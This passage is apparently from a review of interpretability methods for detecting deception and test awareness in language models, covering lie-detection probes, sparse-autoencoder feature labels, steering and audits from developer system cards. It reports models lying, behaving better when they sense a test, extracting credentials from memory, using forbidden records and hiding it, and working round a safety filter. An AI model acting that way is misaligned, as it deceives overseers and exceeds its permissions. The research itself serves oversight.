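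Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, applied the idea to directions in a model's activity. They used hazardous questions from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by open-weight models. Lies in this part of the collection are usually false claims not to know the answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of 139 lies take this form, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916. Researchers using these questions could easily label a feature "deception" when it responds to "I do not know".

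The researchers therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consist of the sentence "I do not know the answer." They tested two kinds of direction:

- A persona direction is the difference between the model's average activity when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. On the identical replies, the three main versions did no better than random directions for Llama and Qwen. They reached only the edge of the random range for Gemma, and one clearly exceeded it for Mistral.
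- A knowledge direction compares 60 questions the model can answer with 60 that nobody can, each followed by the same denial. It separated lies from honest replies in two of the four models, narrowly did so in a third and failed in the fourth.

The persona directions mostly followed the wording, so "deception" is a poor label for them on this kind of lie. For the knowledge direction, "knows the answer" would be more accurate than "deception", because that direction identifies lies only among replies that deny knowledge. The false and honest denials answer different questions, so the test can't rule out every other cue.

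### Different types of lie

If a model represents deception in several different ways, how well a detector works should depend on the type of lie. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes fabrication (producing false content), omission (leaving out relevant facts) and pragmatic distortion (misleading without saying anything false, for example through selective evidence). "False statement" would be too narrow a label for a feature that responds to all three.

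In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other sets of lies. They compared ordinary activity in Gemma 2 27B with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the AUC for simple linear probes. The probes in the last column were trained on half of the same set and read the model's activity after the question "Was your last response deceptive?"

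| Lie in the test set | Ordinary activity | Autoencoder features | Features, trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about its own identity | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denial of knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denial of knowing a hazardous answer | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

Autoencoder features were about as useful as the model's ordinary activations, so information lost by the autoencoder is not the main cause of the poor results. Probes did much better on lies like those in their training data. This fits the idea that deception has no single representation, but a probe trained and tested on the same set can also learn cues specific to that set, such as the phrase "I do not know".

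The result for denials of hazardous knowledge is worse than guessing, and Mistral Small's was even lower, at 0.13 to 0.14. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents such a denial in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. The findings of Al Zami and colleagues point to a simpler possibility, that the probe treats admissions of ignorance as honest. It would then rank these replies backwards, because most of the lies are false admissions of ignorance.

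No single type of training lie worked best overall. In an earlier layer of Mistral Small, probes trained on exaggeration were best at detecting false identities, those trained on fabrication were best for wrong answers to hazardous questions, and those trained on omission were best for denials of hazardous knowledge. In a later layer, fabrication was best for false identities, and omission was best for both wrong answers and denials. Training on all three types together was never best. The researchers didn't test whether these differences were statistically significant.

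*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compares general lie detectors with probes chosen for specific sets of lies. On ten sets of lies by Gemma 2 9B, a standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689, the best single replacement reached 0.721, and choosing a separate probe for each set raised the average to 0.797. Some of the last gain may be luck, because the researchers chose each set's probe using its test results. The paper also cites earlier work in which similar probes flagged fiction and role-play, the same false alarms as in the example of 450 harmless stories.

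Different kinds of deception may still have something in common. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told because the situation rewarded them. The model's directions for the two kinds of lie had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. A probe trained on spontaneous deception correctly classified 98% of the instructed examples, and the best probe trained on instructed deception correctly classified 89% of the spontaneous ones.

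The overlap was much less useful for recognising the type of lie. A probe trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. At least in this model, "deception" seems to describe the part of the activity that different lies share, while the rest depends on the type of lie and the reason for telling it.

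## Feature labels in the audits that developers run before release

AI developers have begun to use feature labels when they assess their own models, and they publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. The developers can read any transcript and adjust any feature, but they still have to decide what each feature means.

### "Fake or suspicious content" in Claude Sonnet 4.5

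A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) on Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers looked for signs of this recognition inside the model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared the final model with an early version from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For each set of test prompts, they ranked features by how much their average activation had risen from the early version to the final one.

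A language model wrote most of the labels, and the researchers replaced some by hand. They singled out four features with handwritten labels. The last column shows the number of misbehaviour tests, out of four, in which each feature had one of the ten largest increases.

| Label | Evidence for the label | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | Fires on false statements and made-up terms; promotes "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" | 4 |
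| Machine-generated text | Fires on boilerplate and nonsense; promotes "lorem", from a standard placeholder text | 3 |
| Rationalism and AI safety | Fires on discussions of AI safety and related websites; promotes "AI" and "Reddit" | 2 |
| Fictional content and entities | Promotes "fictional" | 1 |

A feature labelled "sexual/NSFW roleplay" also ranked in the top ten on three tests and came first on one. The researchers did not treat this feature as a sign of test awareness. It might have been an obvious candidate with the broader label "role-play", so the wording of labels probably affected which features they studied.

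They added six more features, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream", and four directions calculated from pairs of contrasting prompts. One pair described the text that followed as a fictional scenario or a real one. None of the ten feature labels mentions an AI being tested. The researchers then suppressed each feature or direction and repeated the tests:

| Test | Responses that mention being tested | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, highest rate after suppression |
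|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the invented scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones. Anthropic concludes that test awareness explains part, but not all, of the newer model's improvement.

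As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features with equal strength. This caused no misaligned actions and a smaller drop in mentions of being tested, so a strong disturbance alone does not explain the results. But random features probably have little to do with wrongdoing, whereas the feature labeled "fake or suspicious content" promotes the word "fraud". That label may be too narrow, and "something isn't right here" might fit better. The scenarios involve hidden payments and deleted evidence, so suppressing a feature with this broader meaning could make the model less likely to detect misconduct, even if it still classified the situation as artificial.

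Anthropic acknowledges that its directions might combine test awareness with ethical behaviour, but considers this unlikely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the features' examples refer to good or bad conduct. The evidence from the follow-up audits is mixed. Suppressing the fictional-versus-real direction, which has no obvious link to fraud, also increased several kinds of bad behaviour. In one audit, researchers suppressed "fake or suspicious content", and the model used private data marked "do not use" while stating that this broke the rules. The model could still recognise misconduct, although it may have given that misconduct less weight.

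A closer control would suppress features for fraud or counterfeit goods in clearly real settings. If that also increased misaligned actions, the experiment would provide weaker evidence about test awareness.

### Flagging training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, one use of labels is to decide which training transcripts to read. The process has five steps:

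1. Researchers list concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score in an unintended way), and use contrasting examples to find a feature for each.
2. They sample transcripts during post-training and record each feature's highest activation in each transcript.
3. They flag a transcript if this value falls in the top 1% relative to a reference set.
4. Claude sorts the flagged transcripts into groups and removes those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
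5. The researchers filter the remaining groups for worrying behaviour and read the worst ones themselves.

The threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature, whatever its label. If 100 features fired independently, about 63% of ordinary transcripts would exceed the threshold for at least one of them, so most of the selection would have to happen in the later steps.

Those steps can correct a label that is too narrow. For example, if a "deception" feature also fires on crime novels, Claude can remove the novels as a group. None of the steps can correct a label that is too broad, because transcripts on which the feature doesn't fire are never read.

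The exact wording of a label may matter little, as one flagged transcript shows. A "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the computer for files about how its work would be scored, and the model eventually found them. "Looking for an unfair advantage" might describe the feature better, but a reader would have found the same search under either label.

### "Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing"

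In another flagged transcript, the model had to delete files as part of a code change. A bug in the training setup left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while it considered this plan.

Anthropic says the solution was valid, but worries that training on it could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction that it "internally represents as morally wrong". This could encourage other misbehaviour later. The worry depends on the label. If the feature responds to regret about any mistake, or to getting round an obstacle, its activation does not show that the model saw anything immoral in emptying the files. A few further inputs could distinguish these descriptions:

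| Test input | Guilt over moral wrongdoing | Regret about any mistake | Getting round an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model admits leaking a secret on purpose | Fires | Fires | Doesn't fire |
| The model admits a harmless slip in arithmetic | Doesn't fire | Fires | Doesn't fire |
| The user suggests emptying the files because the tool is missing | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire | Fires |

All three descriptions would have led a reader to the transcript and the bug, but only the first supports the concern about training a model to do what it considers wrong.

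The researchers interpreted a similar case more cautiously. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed with the filter, then planned to leave a place for the user to add the setting later. Features for policy violations, evasion and secrecy fired. A second tool, which describes the model's internal activity in words, suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features showed the model was getting around a check, but not that it thought this was wrong. The researchers don't describe a reading from the second tool for the emptied files.

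### A feature that can encourage or prevent the same action

In one session, a user asked Claude Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the signed change. The model lacked the credentials to sign it and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired during the attempt. Steering can test a label like this one, but the result may depend on the steering strength.

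The researchers replayed the session with this feature raised or lowered:

| Change to the feature | What the model does |
|---|---|
| None | Often searches for the credentials |
| Lowered | Doesn't consider searching memory and works by ordinary means |
| Raised | Often calls the task unsafe and refuses |

Both changes reduced the search for credentials. In some other cases, raising a feature moderately made misbehaviour more common, while raising it further led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and disapproval of it. On this account, a moderate increase prompts the action, and a larger one triggers the disapproval.

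The label "unsafe and risky code" is too narrow a description of what the feature does because it leaves out the disapproval. An auditor who raised the feature to provoke the worst behaviour might see only refusals and conclude that the model was safe. With the label "a warning about unsafe code", the auditor would expect the refusals but not the cases where moderate steering makes misbehaviour more common.

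The researchers also compared the feature's direction with directions for emotions. The ten most similar were all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", but those three each had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature, so each accounts for less than 2% of its squared length. These results fit a negative connotation but would not justify labelling the feature "disgust".

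### How a feature came to be called "provocative"

Researchers can also find the features that cause a behaviour before they name them. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied two models at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and then misbehaved more widely. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They collected pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts, 35 for the first model and 148 for the second.

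They estimated how much each feature contributed to an answer with

contribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the model's activity at a token of the prompt, and ā is the model's average activity over many prompts. The gradient g measures how a small change in activity would affect the loss, which is lower when the model gives the answer a higher probability. A feature contributes most if it is unusually active and its activity makes the answer more likely. For example, a feature that is 3 units above its average and lowers the loss by 0.2 per unit contributes 0.6, while a feature that is only 0.1 units above its average and lowers the loss by 1 per unit contributes 0.1.

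The researchers averaged these values over the prompt and subtracted each feature's contribution to the good answer from its contribution to the bad one. They kept the 100 features with the largest differences for each model. The formula is only an approximation, so they steered with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. Steering changed the behaviour with more of these features than with 100 features chosen for differences in activation between the misaligned model and an aligned one.

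The same feature came first for both models. It was also the strongest at steering well-behaved models into either fault, with increases of 53% in misalignment and 40% in undesirable agreement. The researchers had three kinds of evidence for a name:

| Evidence | What it suggested |
|---|---|
| Words whose directions are most similar to the feature's | Drama and extremes, such as "outrage", "EVERYTHING", "utterly" and "evil" |
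| Texts that activate it most, as read by GPT-5 | Long political arguments and emotional public commentary |
| Texts written while steering, as read by GPT-5 | Provocative, aggressive and often violent language |

They called it the "provocative" feature, which describes its effect better than the texts that activate it. This is reasonable because they had selected it for its effect. But someone using it to detect provocative text might find many long articles about government policy. A label based only on the activating texts, "political argument", would have made the feature's link to bad health advice look like an accident.

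Another possible name is "strong emphasis", which would cover "EVERYTHING" and "utterly" as well as the violent language. The researchers call it surprising that one feature drives both broad misalignment and undue agreement, but it would be less surprising if the feature made any position more extreme, since agreeing too eagerly with a user is also a kind of exaggeration. The choice of name changes how the steering results are explained but not the results themselves.

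### A new description for every activation

A fixed label has to fit every input on which a feature fires. The second tool in the Claude Mythos Preview audit avoids this by writing a new description of the model's whole internal activity at one token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train such a tool from two copies of the model:

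1. The verbalizer receives the activity h and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces an estimate ĥ.
3. The error is the squared distance between h and ĥ. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

Starting with untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this step, the system explained about 30% to 40% of the variation in the model's activity, and full training raised that to 60% to 80%. A further penalty helps keep the descriptions readable.

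The reward discourages vague descriptions because the reconstructor cannot reliably recover what the text leaves out. When the researchers shortened the descriptions to two or three sentences, the reconstructions became much worse. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made little difference.

However, the reward can favour a detail that is usually wrong. Suppose a text mentions one of ten equally common dog breeds, and the model's activity is

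h = s + ½b

where s stands for "dog" and b for the breed. All these directions are perpendicular and of length 1. The verbalizer can write only "dog", or it can also name a breed and be right 40% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other nine.

| Description | How the reconstructor treats it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | Averages over the ten breeds | 0.225 |
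| "Dalmatian", right 40% of the time | Takes the breed as certain | 0.300 |
| "Dalmatian", right 40% of the time | Allows for mistakes | 0.200 |

Because the reconstructor trains alongside the verbalizer, it can learn how reliable each word is. Naming a breed then reduces the error, whereas the guess would increase the error if the reconstructor treated every word as certain. A person reading the description would still be misled 60% of the time. The reward therefore favours details that are informative to the reconstructor, which may be more specific than a human reader can trust.

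Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims that descriptions made about the text the model was reading. Haiku judged a substantial share of the claims false, and that share stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were right more often than specific ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source that the passage did not mention.

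Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. Deleting a false but related claim did more harm than deleting an unrelated one, as we would expect if wrong details still carry some information. These differences were too noisy to show which individual claims were false. Claims that recurred at nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers recommend looking for repeated themes and checking them by other methods. They could measure accuracy only for claims about the text, and claims about what the model believes may be more or less reliable.

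### Reaching the broader concept

Free-form descriptions can help when a dictionary's features are too specific. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI auditors a model that had learned to exploit known faults in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. One fault was a preference for chocolate in recipes. The auditors had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting these faults.

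A sparse autoencoder revealed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them. With a natural language autoencoder, some auditors found descriptions that identified a habit as a "known reward model bias". They could succeed without seeing the model's training data. The natural language autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of individual habits they found.

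The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from two thirds of the way through often named specific habits but not the broader concept. A description can therefore be correct for one layer and still leave out the broader concept an auditor needs.

Breadth also matters when researchers count descriptions. To measure test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, they sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if a language model judged that at least one description showed awareness. "This is a safety evaluation context" counted, as did "thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which names a test. "Indian chemistry exam format" did not count, although it also describes an exam question. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions, so it applied their rule well,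 but a broader rule would have given a higher rate of test awareness.

The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing tests. The descriptions probably reflected that topic, just as a "deception" feature may respond to talk about deception. Rare errors also add up because the method checks 50 tokens in each transcript. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts.

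The method detected awareness in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those 10 tests the model never mentioned being tested. The measured rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. But on a blackmail test, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how often a model believes it is in a test.

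Anthropic found signs of test awareness, most of it unspoken, in 7.6% of Claude Mythos Preview's turns in behavioural audits, compared with 0.3% in internal coding sessions. The difference is informative, but another 9.4% of the audit turns were ambiguous. A separate detector, built from prompts that did and didn't mention a test, agreed only weakly with the descriptions.

### Labels for screening and labels as evidence

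The best defence of an inexact label is that it may only need to direct someone to the right transcript. OpenAI organises the monitoring of its own AI agents this way. According to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), detectors that read internal activity form the lowest layer, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The later layers can dismiss false alarms from the lowest one.

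Developers have a growing reason to use such detectors despite their flaws. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that models may do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning, so reading that reasoning could catch fewer problems. Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

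The defence fails when an auditor treats the absence of a feature from the results as evidence of safety. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no deception or secrecy features among those whose activation had changed during training, but Anthropic warned that this did not rule out strategic deception. The method could easily miss it because researchers averaged activations over all tokens. A feature that fires at strength 10 on 5 of 5,000 tokens averages only 0.01, so it would rank below a formatting feature that fires at strength 1 on a tenth of the tokens and averages 0.1. A deception feature that was equally active before and after training would not appear at all.

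The absence of feature activity served more directly as evidence in one investigation of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had been told not to read certain database records, but its search was too broad and returned one containing the answer to its task. It used the answer and hid that it had done so. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that the search's breadth was an accident.

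How much that silence tells us depends on how often the features miss deliberate violations. Suppose an auditor initially thinks accident and intent equally likely, and the features stay silent in 95% of accidents:

| Deliberate violations on which the features stay silent | Chance that a silent case was an accident |
|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 70% | 58% |

Features for cheating and possessing privileged information fired once the answer appeared, so they can respond to this kind of situation. But they may respond to having the answer and not to planning to get it. The label "cheating" would then be too broad, and the features' inactivity during the search would be weak evidence about intent.

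Auditors can't measure the miss rate by reading flagged transcripts, because the missed cases are in the unflagged ones. They would have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts or plant violations of a known kind. OpenAI uses related checks on its monitors, including audits of current traffic and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.
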